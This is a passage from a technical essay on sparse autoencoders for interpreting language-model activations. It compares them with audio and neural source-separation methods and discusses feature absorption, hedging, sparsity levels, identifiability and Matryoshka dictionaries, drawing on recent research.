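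A separation method amounts to a rule for choosing t. The table compares three rules when one, two or three features are active with strength 1.

| Rule | Subtracts from each strength | True code (1, 0, 0) | True code (1, 1, 0) | True code (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of squares (pseudoinverse) | the mean | (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) | (1/3, 1/3, −2/3) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Smallest sum of absolute values, either sign | the median | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 0) |
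| Smallest sum, no negative values | the minimum | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The pseudoinverse spreads even a single feature over all three latents. A sparse code that allows negative values recovers a single feature correctly but fails when features 1 and 2 are both present. Their sum is (1/2, √3/2), which equals −d₃, so a code with one negative latent for feature 3, the only absent feature, is sparser than the true code with two positive latents. Forbidding negative values rules this code out and leaves the correct pair.

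No rule can detect the three features when all three are active at equal strength, because they cancel to zero. More generally, adding the same amount to all three strengths doesn't change the activation, so strengths of (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) produce the same activation as (0.4, 0.2, 0).

ReLU fixes the sign of each latent in an SAE. If features never take negative values, it also rules out wrong codes that optimizing for sparsity alone would select.

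### Assigning cells to voices

Audio engineers avoid much of this ambiguity by changing how they represent the sound. Yılmaz and Rickard (2004), in *Blind Separation of Speech Mixtures via Time-Frequency Masking*, cut recordings into short overlapping windows and measured the strength and phase of each frequency in each window, which gives a grid of time-frequency cells. Most of the energy in speech falls in a small share of these cells, and two voices rarely have strong energy in the same one. If each cell has one dominant voice, the engineer can keep one speaker's cells, set the rest to zero and convert the result back into sound.

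Yılmaz and Rickard tested how well this could work by building the masks from the original voices. In mixtures of four talkers, they kept the cells in which one voice exceeded the sum of the others by at least 5 decibels. These cells preserved 83% of that voice's energy, and the output contained about 27 times as much energy from that voice as from the other three (14.32 decibels). By their own listening tests, separation at this level sounds perfect. A window of 1,024 samples (64 milliseconds) worked best, and much longer windows made the voices overlap more.

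Independence alone would not produce this result. In *On the Approximate W-Disjoint Orthogonality of Speech*, Rickard and Yılmaz (2002) compared two voices with two independent recordings of white noise. The noises overlapped in many cells because white noise spreads its energy evenly. Sources rarely overlap when they are both sparse and roughly independent.

Nobody has the original voices in a real recording, and Yılmaz and Rickard called finding the masks from a single mixture an open problem. With two microphones, they could find them from the recordings alone. If only one voice is active in a cell, the ratio of the two microphones' values there is

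X₂/X₁ = a e^(−iωδ),

where ω is the frequency, a is how much louder the voice is at the second microphone, and δ is how much later it arrives. What the speaker is saying cancels out. Every cell therefore provides an estimate of a and δ, and a histogram of these estimates has one peak per speaker. The method counts the peaks, assigns each cell to a peak and so separates any number of voices from two recordings, provided that they overlap little. The microphones must also be close together, about 2 centimetres apart for speech sampled at 16 kHz, or the delay becomes ambiguous.

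The analogy supports using sparsity to separate features in activations, but not masking, which assigns each time-frequency cell to a single voice. A cell gives two measurements of one active voice, while a token might give 768 measurements of 40 active features, so we can't assign the whole token to one feature. Engineers can also choose the window that makes voices overlap least, but the network has already fixed which features are active together on a token.

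### A sparse model of hearing

*Sparse Representations for the Cocktail Party Problem* (Asari, Pearlmutter and Zador, 2006) proposes that the brain separates sounds by finding a sparse code. About 30,000 neurons carry signals from the human cochlea, and the auditory cortex has at least a thousand times as many. Many patterns of cortical activity could therefore represent the same sound, and the paper suggests that the cortex selects the sparsest.

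They tested the idea in a simulation with one ear. The head and outer ear filter a sound differently depending on its direction, strengthening some frequencies and weakening others. From solo recordings of five instruments, Asari and colleagues learned 15 typical spectra per instrument, then passed all 75 through the filters for three directions. This produced a dictionary of 225 atoms for signals with 75 frequency bands. For each short segment y of a mixture, the model solved

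minimise |c₁| + |c₂| + … subject to y = Dc,

with some allowance for noise. Each latent stood for a particular spectrum coming from a particular direction.

In one test, a trumpet and two harps playing the same note came from three directions. The sparse code separated them well, although the harps differed only in how the ear had filtered them. The pseudoinverse did not separate them well, and instead attributed the sound to small amounts of clarinet and cello from every direction. Over 20,000 random mixtures of three sources, the sparse code consistently did better than the pseudoinverse, but it also failed when the sources had no sparse description.

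The simulated sounds were not very sparse by the standards of SAEs. A single musical sound used a median of 0.61 atoms per frequency band, while an SAE with 40 active latents on 768-dimensional activations uses 0.05 latents per dimension.

Asari and colleagues distinguish unmixing from grouping. The sparse code first breaks the mixture into spectra. The direction attached to each latent then serves as a tag, and adding up all latents with the same tag recovers one source. When all the sources came from the same direction, the model could still find a useful set of spectra but could not group them by source. Asari and colleagues suggest using other cues, such as common onset, as tags instead, but SAE latents have no such tags.

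The model is evidence that a sparse code can solve the problem, but much weaker evidence that the brain uses one. The setup also made the task much easier, because the dictionary came from unmixed recordings and the model was given the locations of the sources. Later, *Sparse Codes for Speech Predict Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields in the Inferior Colliculus* (2012) related sparse dictionaries trained on speech to the responses of real neurons below the cortex, where Asari and colleagues had thought such a code less likely.

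### When is a sparse code unique?

The general method is sparse coding, which the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced in 1996 to explain the responses of neurons in the visual cortex. It minimises the same loss as the basic SAE, but searches for the best code z for each input instead of computing it in one step. It then adjusts the dictionary D to lower the total loss over all inputs, and alternates between the two steps. Sparse coding made word embeddings easier to interpret well before SAEs became popular. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which people spotted the odd word out 57% of the time with ordinary embeddings and 71% of the time with sparse ones.

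Whether the sparsest code is the true one depends on how much the atoms overlap. Mutual coherence measures the worst case. For atoms of unit length, it is

μ = max |dᵢ · dⱼ| over all pairs i ≠ j.

By a standard result, if a code has k active latents and k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, no other code for the same input has k or fewer. Here μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two latents' directions. The three directions have μ = 1/2, so the guarantee covers one active feature. It can't be extended to two, because a signed code gets one pair of active features wrong.

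This guarantee is too strict for SAEs, which often use more active latents than it allows. No set of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions can have a coherence below about 0.033, so the guarantee covers at most 15 active latents, even for the best possible dictionary.

The restricted isometry property looks at groups of atoms instead of pairs. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most a given number of nonzero latents. The reconstruction then has nearly the same length as its code, as it would if the atoms were perpendicular. To see why this makes codes unique, suppose that two codes with k active latents each give the same activation. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, and D maps it to zero. If the property holds for 2k latents with δ below 1, only a difference of zero is possible. Among the three directions, any two atoms have δ = 1/2,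 but all three have δ = 1 because they can cancel.

Checking this property directly is infeasible for a large dictionary, since there are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 atoms from 4,096. But random dictionaries usually do much better than their coherence suggests. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) cites a result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. For n suitably random atoms with k active, recovery is exact once the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times k ln(n/k). With 40 of 4,096 latents active, k ln(n/k) is about 185, so 768 dimensions are enough if the constant is below about 4. Nobody knows whether a language model's feature directions are random enough for this result to apply.

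### The gap between encoder and solver

A sparse code may be unique and still be hard for an SAE's encoder to find. A simple iterative solver starts from z = 0 and repeats

z ← ReLU(z + Dᵀ(x − Dz)).

Each pass computes what the current code leaves unexplained and adjusts every latent by how well its atom matches that remainder. The first pass gives ReLU(Dᵀx), the output of an SAE encoder with zero biases and weights that match its atoms, and the SAE makes no further passes.

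Suppose that in the three-direction example, feature 1 has strength 1 and feature 2 has strength 0.4. The first pass returns (0.8, 0, 0). Feature 2 contributes 0.4 to its own latent, but feature 1 contributes −0.5, so the total is negative and ReLU sets it to 0. The second pass subtracts the estimate of feature 1 from the activation and finds feature 2 in the remainder, giving (0.8, 0.3, 0). The third gives (0.95, 0.3, 0), and further passes approach the true code, (1, 0.4, 0).

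Training may choose other encoder weights, but none recover the features' strengths exactly. The strength of feature 1 is x · (1, 1/√3) when feature 2 is also active, and x · (1, −1/√3) when feature 3 is. A ReLU unit applies the same linear formula whenever its output is positive, so it can't compute both. Asari and colleagues similarly concluded that neurons can decode a sparse code linearly, but that encoding requires a different linear rule for each set of active features.

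*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves more generally that an encoder made of one linear map and a fixed nonlinearity must fall short of the best sparse codes, even when compressed sensing guarantees that those codes are recoverable. This shortfall is called the amortisation gap because an SAE learns one function for all inputs instead of solving for each input's code separately. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough and training succeeds.

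*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of how much this matters in practice. The test kept a trained dictionary and replaced only its encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a solver that adds one atom at a time and refits all the strengths after each addition. Each dictionary was scored by how much of a language model's predictive performance remained when reconstructions replaced the model's activations. With the most compressed dictionaries, the solver raised this score by 0.073 for a Qwen model and 0.118 for a Llama model. It was also about 140 times slower, processing 13,000 tokens per second compared with the encoder's 1.8 million.

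However, a better solver can't make up for a bad dictionary. In the simulations in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, SAEs scored between 0.2 and 0.5 on how well their latents matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Sparse coding that solved each sample separately scored close to 1. Running an iterative solver on the SAE's dictionary did not close the gap, so the SAEs had also learned the wrong atoms.

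The one-step encoder may not be the only problem, for two reasons. First, *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) shows that a one-step encoder can recover sparse codes well if training uses the known features to adjust the directions and the encoder together. A language model might likewise arrange its features so that its own simple operations can read them, which was the reason Bricken and colleagues gave for keeping their encoder simple. Second, better codes don't reliably improve interpretability. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) surveys iterative encoders and reports that they made interventions more selective on one model, while on another, matching pursuit SAEs improved reconstruction but did worse at sparse probing.

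### What trained autoencoders recover

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three directions to show how features can vanish. When the features have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, an encoder whose weights match the true directions returns (0.3, 0, 0). Part of this loss is unavoidable, because equal strengths along the three directions cancel. Even a perfect non-negative solver would lose the shared 0.3 and return (0.4, 0.2, 0). The encoder causes the rest of the loss, including the complete loss of feature 2.

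Cui and colleagues prove that an SAE can recover all features as the chance of any one being active approaches zero, because features then almost never occur together and so rarely interfere with each other. For denser features, they propose giving less weight in the loss to dimensions that many features share, and report that this makes latents easier to interpret.

They also claim that when overlapping features form regular shapes such as this triangle, the true directions minimise the reconstruction loss at any level of sparsity. That looks too strong. Their loss has no sparsity penalty, and four atoms pointing right, left, up and down can rebuild every point in the plane exactly. The three true directions can't do this with a one-step encoder. An SAE could therefore reach zero reconstruction error even though most of its atoms don't point along any feature's direction.

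Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found something similar in larger simulations, despite including a sparsity penalty. He placed 256 features at random in 64 dimensions, with an average of at most about eight active at a time, and trained 200 SAEs across ten settings. The SAEs reconstructed their inputs nearly perfectly, but none recovered all the features. He counted a feature as recovered if it had its own atom with a cosine of at least 0.95. The typical feature's closest atom had a cosine between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting, and the learned codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones.

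Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing. Plascencia then trained another 3,300 SAEs with the usual small random batches, and none recovered the full set either, though a third of them could not have because they had only 128 atoms. Even in the best setting, fewer than 5% of the features had a matching atom.

The low reconstruction error is not very surprising, because in 64 dimensions, 128 atoms, with a pair pointing in opposite directions along each axis, could rebuild any activation exactly with at most half of them active at once. The failure to find sparser codes is more worrying, but the experiment used only one random dictionary and a plain SAE without the refinements researchers now use.

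### Stable dictionaries and unstable codes

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, but researchers can train an SAE twice and compare the results. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs give nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign. This is a weaker requirement than finding the true features, since two runs could learn the same wrong features.

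They prove that agreement on the dictionary doesn't guarantee agreement on the codes. Their construction places four atoms in one plane, for example

(1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5.

The point (1, 1) is the sum of the first two atoms and also √5/3 times the sum of the last two. One encoder could use the first pair and another the second. Both would use the same dictionary, reconstruct the point perfectly and activate two latents, but they would have no active latent in common.

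The restricted isometry property would rule this out, but nobody can check it for every group of atoms. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for groups made up of the latents active on one input in the data and those active on another. Atoms that never appear together in such a group may overlap freely.

They made three changes to a standard TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest latents:

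- Latents can be negative, and the SAE keeps the k largest in absolute value (AbsTopK). Ordinary SAEs often learn two opposite atoms for one direction, which wastes capacity and raises coherence.
- A penalty discourages overlap between atoms that are likely to be active together. For a set of atoms S, it is the sum of (dᵢ · dⱼ)² over all ordered pairs in S with i ≠ j, divided by the size of S. The SAE with both of these changes is the iSAE.
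- The encoder takes five steps instead of one, each correcting the previous code. Adding this gives the iSAE-ME.

Nelson and colleagues tested all versions on synthetic data and on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both datasets had 768 dimensions, and the SAEs had 4,096 atoms. In the table, code overlap compares two training runs by dividing the number of latents active in both by the number active in either. Dictionary similarity is the average cosine between matched atoms.

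| | Synthetic: error | Synthetic: code overlap | Synthetic: dictionary similarity | Pythia: error | Pythia: code overlap | Pythia: dictionary similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.606 | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.935 | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.933 | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

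On synthetic data, the five-step encoder made the SAE almost perfectly stable. The AbsTopK SAE's dictionaries were already similar, but its own encoder reached a code overlap of 0.487, while orthogonal matching pursuit reached 0.914 with the same dictionaries. Some of the improvement over TopK comes from the design of the test, because the synthetic strengths could be negative and ordinary TopK latents can't be.

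The results on Pythia are much more mixed. Allowing negative latents raised the code overlap from 0.398 to 0.631, or from roughly 23 to 31 shared latents out of 40, but made reconstruction slightly worse. If many language model features are one-sided, the worse reconstruction would make sense, and some of the signed SAE's overlap might come from wrong codes like those in the three-direction example. The overlap penalty made the encoder less stable, although it helped the external solver. The five-step encoder had the lowest error but was less stable than the original TopK SAE. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find a consistent solution.

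Stability did not bring clear benefits on SAEBench either. Sparse probing accuracy was between 0.906 and 0.909 for all four versions, and TopK was best at removing spurious correlations from a classifier.

Nelson and colleagues also prove that two SAEs must nearly agree if both have low reconstruction error and satisfy the relaxed isometry property, and if the strengths within each set of active latents vary enough. While checking the proof by computer with help from GPT-6 Astra, they found that their original version of the last condition was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

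The remaining condition is that, for every latent, it must be possible to draw two inputs that both activate it and have no other active latent in common. A latent that is active only when a particular other latent is active violates this, because any two inputs that activate the first also activate the second. The theorem would therefore not apply if one latent stood for being inside a Python function and another for being inside computer code.

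## What goes wrong when features are not independent?

It is reasonable to treat two strangers' voices as independent because they have separate causes, so a pause by one speaker is hardly any evidence about whether the other is speaking. Features don't have separate causes, since they all describe the same text, and logic and writers' habits link many of them.

### Four kinds of dependence

If feature A is active on 10% of tokens, feature B is active on 4%, and the two are independent, they will be active together on 0.4% of tokens. Features, like sounds, can depart from independence in at least four ways.

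| | Meaning | Example with features | Example with sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | B is more or less common when A is active | medical text and numbers | two musicians playing in time |
| Implication | B is active only when A is | "dog" and "animal" | a singer who never sings without the piano |
| Mutual exclusion | A and B are never active together | the word "dog" and the word "cat" | two people who take turns to speak |
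| Constant co-occurrence | A and B are always active together | "English" and "Latin alphabet", if all the text is English | the strings of one piano note, which the same hammer strikes |

With plain correlation, every combination of A and B still occurs, but more or less often than it would if they were independent. In the other three cases, at least one combination never occurs. A missing combination often matters more than how strong the correlation is.

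Sounds can be dependent but uncorrelated. Two violinists who play different notes in time with each other get louder and softer together, but the air pressure from each violin swings above and below its average hundreds of times a second, so the two pressures can be uncorrelated. The same was true in the ICA example with random signs, and whitening did no harm there. But if features are never negative and are active together more often than they would be by chance, their strengths will normally be correlated, and whitening will remove a correlation that belongs to the true features.

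### The animal and the dog

Suppose that "animal" is active on 10% of tokens and "dog" on 4%, always together with "animal". Each feature has strength 1 when active, and their directions a and d are perpendicular. There is no superposition here, since there are two dimensions for two features.

One dictionary has the true atoms, a and d. Another has the atoms a and a + d, so a single latent can represent a dog token.

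| Token | Share of tokens | Activation | True code | Merged code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No animal | 90% | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Animal other than a dog | 6% | a | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dog | 4% | a + d | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Average number of active latents | | | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, so they differ only in their sparsity penalty, which is lower for the merged code. A researcher who looked at the strongest examples of the first latent would see cats, horses and fish and label it "animal", but that label would be wrong on 40% of animal tokens.

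ICA has no sparsity penalty, but it can't return the true code either. The covariance of the two true features is 0.04 − 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.036, which gives a correlation of about 0.61, and ICA's outputs must be uncorrelated. If one output is "dog", the other has to be proportional to

animal − 0.94 × dog,

which is 1 for other animals and about 0.06 for dogs. This is almost the merged code. If one output is "animal" instead, the other has to be proportional to dog − 0.4 × animal, which is 0.6 for dogs and −0.4 for other animals. The first pair has excess kurtoses of about 20 and 12, and the second pair about 5 and 9. A search for heavy tails would therefore tend towards the merged code, so ICA is not a good check on an SAE for this particular error.

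### Feature absorption

The latent for a general feature can stay inactive on some inputs that contain the feature, because the atom of a more specific latent already includes the general feature's direction. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this failure feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

They also showed why training would drift towards it. Let δ measure the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The encoder reads "animal" along a − δd, and the atom for "dog" is d + δa. On a dog token the animal latent is then 1 − δ and the dog latent is 1, so the reconstruction is

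(1 − δ)a + (d + δa) = a + d,

which is exact for every δ. In the example above, the average sum of the two latents is 0.14 − 0.04δ. Every small step towards absorption lowers the loss, and nothing in the reconstruction error pushes back. (The proof lets the dog atom grow longer than the others. If all atoms must have unit length, complete absorption costs about 0.117 instead of 0.10, which is still less than 0.14.)

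Training a small SAE gave the same result. Chanin and colleagues used four features with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions, one active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5%. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one of the rare features could occur only with the common one, the SAE merged that pair but recovered the other two. Even when the rare feature occurred without the common one 5% of the time, the activation of the common feature's latent still dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 on inputs that contained both.

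They looked for absorption in language models using spelling, because the right answer is known for every token. The token "short" implies "starts with S" just as "dog" implies "animal". One Gemma Scope SAE for an early layer of Gemma 2 2B had a latent that was active on most tokens beginning with S, but not on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's atom had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, found by training a linear classifier on labelled activations. That was about a fifth of the main latent's cosine, but the "short" latent was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of the direction.

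Setting the "short" latent to zero affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent's atom, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the network was using the general "starts with S" feature on that token, and that the SAE had put it in the "short" latent, where nobody inspecting the "starts with S" latent would find it.

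They found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries and lower L0. The rates are probably too low, because the measure counted a case only if the main latents were completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominated. The measure also stopped working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point the model had copied the letter to a later token. *SAEBench* (2025) avoids this layer limit by checking how much of the classifier's direction the main latents account for, without intervening on the model.

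Spelling is an unusual subject, so these rates may not carry over to features of meaning, but there are similar cases. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent was active on female words and names in general. In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent.

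### Merging in the other direction

Specific features can also disappear into a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption as well, although here the parent ("fruit") replaces the children (such as "apple" and "pear"). They give each child the direction v + αrᵢ, where v is the shared parent direction, rᵢ is specific to the child and perpendicular to everything else, and α is the size of the specific part. Suppose k children are active on a token and each active latent adds a penalty of λ.

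- One latent per child gives no reconstruction error and costs λk.
- A single latent for v costs λ and leaves an error of α²k.

The single latent is cheaper when

λ > α²k/(k − 1).

The threshold is 2α² with two active children and about 1.33α² with four. With one active child there is no threshold, because a parent latent incurs the same penalty as a child latent and also leaves an error. This limits how far the formula applies to language, since a token that means "apple" rarely also means "pear".

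In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, trained SAEs switched strategies within one step of the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. They then ranked families of related words by how much better the atoms of a Pythia-160M SAE matched the parent direction than the child directions. On held-out families, this ranking followed the prediction, with rank correlations of −0.605 in layer 6 and −0.914 in layer 11 after controlling for family size. They had planned to test individual latents instead, but dropped that test as the main measure because family size dominated the result. Adding the parent direction to the model's activations had the same median effect on its output as adding a child direction. The results support the idea that these SAEs represent families partly through a shared direction, but they don't show a separate atom for each parent.

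### Too few latents

Absorption requires a latent for each feature. An SAE with only one latent for both "animal" and "dog" fails differently, because the best single atom points along neither feature. An atom along a leaves out d on every dog token, which gives an average squared error of 0.04. An atom along 2a + d, with the encoder reading along the same direction, halves that error to 0.02.

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging and show that correlation is enough to cause it when an SAE has fewer latents than features. With one latent for two features, a positive correlation added some of the second feature to the atom for the first, and a negative correlation subtracted some. A strong sparsity penalty prevented the error when the correlation was positive and weak, but not when it was negative or when one feature implied the other. With a latent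 for every feature, the SAE recovered the correlated features correctly, so correlation alone need not be a problem.

In practice, SAEs probably have too few latents to avoid hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to SAEs already trained on Gemma 2 2B and continued training. Without hedging, the old atoms should have changed little in the directions of the new ones, but they shifted more in those directions than in random ones. The shift was much larger in SAEs with at most about 4,000 latents, but it persisted at 65,536, the largest size tested.

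Dictionary size therefore involves a trade-off. A larger dictionary reduces hedging but gives absorption more opportunities, and a smaller one does the reverse.

### A wrong L0

Similar mixing happens when an SAE has enough latents but can't activate enough of them at once. If only one latent can be active per token, the true dictionary for "animal" and "dog" has an average error of 0.04, while the merged dictionary has none.

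Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested the effect of correlation using five features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was active 40% of the time, so two were active on average. The first feature had a correlation of +0.4 with each of the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then trained another SAE with an L0 of 1.8, starting from the correct dictionary. The atoms for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature. When the correlation was −0.4, this component was negative, and when the correlation was zero, there was no mixing. Because training began at the correct dictionary, the mixing can't be explained by the SAE getting stuck before reaching it.

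Negative components may be more troubling than positive ones, since most features in language are unrelated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a little negative Harry Potter. Adding that latent's vector to an activation to steer a model could push the activation in a direction that corresponds to no concept. They suspect this helps explain why steering with SAEs often disappoints.

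In a larger simulation, 50 features had random correlations and 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Researchers usually compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, so they would have rejected the correct dictionary here. An L0 of 5 affected all the latents, whereas an L0 of 18 also caused errors but left many latents intact. An SAE that started training with an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 found the right features, but one that started at 2 and went up to 11 did not fully recover.

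They also prove that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error if an active feature's latent is ever left out because others are selected instead. Suppose feature j is active but its latent is not selected, while the latent for feature i is. Tilting atom i slightly towards feature j then recovers part of feature j's missing contribution. The proof doesn't explain all of the simulations, though. Because strengths are positive, it predicts a positive tilt whatever the correlation, but some simulations showed a negative tilt or none. The proof leaves out the offset b, which can absorb the features' average contribution. That absorption may be why the tilt follows the sign of the correlation in practice.

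Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign of it. If many atoms contain a bit of the same feature, they become more alike. In the simulations, the average absolute cosine between pairs of atoms was lowest at the true L0. They also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at a range of L0 values. In both models, the average cosine rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and sparse probing worked best around that same value. Most public SAEs whose L0 they could find had an L0 below 100.

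The agreement between the two measures is encouraging, but 200 is a rough figure. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the cosine was nearly flat over a wide range of L0s, so it is better at ruling out an L0 that is too low than at picking the best one. The measure might also mislead if true features have similar directions, as those for "dog" and "cat" may. In the spelling study, the cleanest first-letter latents came from SAEs of the same model with an L0 between about 25 and 100. Different features may need different thresholds. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents were active too often and others not often enough. SAEs that learn a threshold for each latent worked better at high L0s.

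A higher L0 reduces absorption too, but Chanin and colleagues concluded that tuning sparsity and dictionary size can't eliminate it. A more powerful encoder may not help either. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested SAEs on large synthetic data sets with correlated, hierarchical and superposed features. SAEs with matching pursuit encoders exploited the overlaps between features to improve reconstruction without learning the true features.

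### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the loss so that absorption has a cost. Bussmann and colleagues divide the dictionary into nested parts. The first m₁ latents must rebuild the activation by themselves, as must the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss is the sum of the errors,

‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + …,

where x̂ᵢ uses only the first mᵢ latents. A latent in the smallest part can't rely on a more specific latent outside it to cover some of its cases.

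In the animal example, suppose the smallest part has one latent and the full dictionary has two. The table gives the average squared error of the smallest part for three choices of its latent.

| First latent | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| "Animal", but inactive on dogs (absorption) | 0.08 |
| "Animal", active on all animals | 0.04 |
| Tilted towards "dog" (hedging) | 0.02 |

The nested loss penalises absorption, but in the inner dictionary a tilted first atom gives a smaller error than the true one. The full dictionary's loss counteracts the tilt, because a tilted first atom and one other atom can't rebuild both kinds of animal token exactly with non-negative latents. Training therefore reaches a compromise between the two. This agrees with the main objection in *Feature Hedging* that the inner parts of a Matryoshka SAE are themselves very narrow SAEs, so the design reduces absorption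 but increases hedging. Giving the parts different weights in the loss improved the balance, but both problems remained.

On Gemma 2 2B, the trade-off looks worthwhile. Bussmann and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 latents in five nested parts, the smallest of which had 2,048. At an L0 of 40, its absorption rate on the first-letter test was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary SAE of the same size. It needed one latent per letter, while the ordinary SAE needed three on average. It was also better at removing one concept from an activation without disturbing others. But it explained slightly less of the variance (70% rather than 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. These tests don't measure hedging directly, so they may miss some of the Matryoshka SAE's drawbacks.

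Matryoshka SAEs mainly address implication, since the nesting favors learning general features first. Correlated or mutually exclusive features that are equally general have no natural order. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) try to weaken the dependence in the data instead, in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*. During training, they replace 30% of the tokens in a text with an ellipsis before the language model processes it. Combined with Matryoshka SAEs at an L0 of 20, this raised a score for freedom from absorption from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia-160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma at an L0 of 80, the score fell from 99.0 to 97.3. Masking random words can plausibly break up accidental associations, but it can't remove an implication that always holds, such as that every dog is an animal.

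SAEs can fail even when features are independent. Bussmann and colleagues point out that an SAE may learn one latent for "red triangle" even if colour and shape are independent, because one active latent is sparser than two. ICA should do better in this case because it looks for independent components, and a "red triangle" latent would not be independent of "red" or "triangle".

### Filling a region instead of assuming independence

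Another branch of source separation replaces independence with knowledge of the values that the sources can take. Bozkurt, Gorguner and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Networks for Source Separation via Local Plasticity and Dendritic Computation*, build on a family of methods that assume the source vector always lies in a known region P. This might be a box, in which every source is between 0 and 1, or a sparse region, in which the sources are non-negative and add up to at most 1. The method chooses an unmixing matrix W to

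maximise log det C, subject to y = Wx and y in P for every sample,

where C is the covariance matrix of the outputs y. Its determinant is the square of a volume and grows as the outputs spread out in more directions. Without the region, the outputs could grow forever. With it, the best solution stretches them until they fill as much of P as possible.

For example, two sources between 0 and 1 may have values that reach all four corners of the unit square. A wrong unmixing matrix would turn the square into a slanted parallelogram, which would have to shrink to fit inside the square, and this would lower the determinant. Correlation between the sources changes how often their values fall near each corner, but it doesn't change the shape they fill. The outputs therefore don't need to be uncorrelated, and Bozkurt and colleagues report that their version remained robust as the correlation between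 sources increased.

The guarantee depends on a scattering condition, which requires the samples to be spread out enough that their convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing them all, matches the shape of P more closely than the best ellipsoid does. Roughly, the samples have to reach into the corners of P. Bozkurt and colleagues don't apply this to language models, so what follows is an inference from their conditions.

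Two features that are merely correlated could meet the condition. Text about medicine exists with and without numbers, and so does other text, so all four corners of the square are occupied. It doesn't matter if one corner is rarely occupied.

"Animal" and "dog" leave the corner (0, 1) empty, because no token is a dog without being an animal. The remaining three corners form a triangle with half the area of the square. Now consider the outputs

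y₁ = animal − δ × dog, y₂ = dog,

for any δ between 0 and 1. The dog tokens move from (1, 1) to (1 − δ, 1), which is still inside the square, and the area of the triangle stays the same. The determinant is 0.00216 for every δ. These are exactly the degrees of absorption from before, and the method has no basis for choosing between them.

The sparse region makes matters worse. The true code adds up to 2 on dog tokens, so it has to shrink to fit, whereas the merged code fits at full size and gets the larger determinant. The sparsity penalty in an SAE causes the same error. A region designed for this pair, in which "dog" can never exceed "animal", would rule out both partial and complete absorption. The only remaining ambiguity would be whether the second output is "dog" or "animal other than a dog", which seems acceptable, but the researcher would have to know beforehand that "dog" implies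 "animal".

Mutually exclusive features are easier to separate. If "dog" and "cat" are never active together, their values reach (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the corners of the sparse region.

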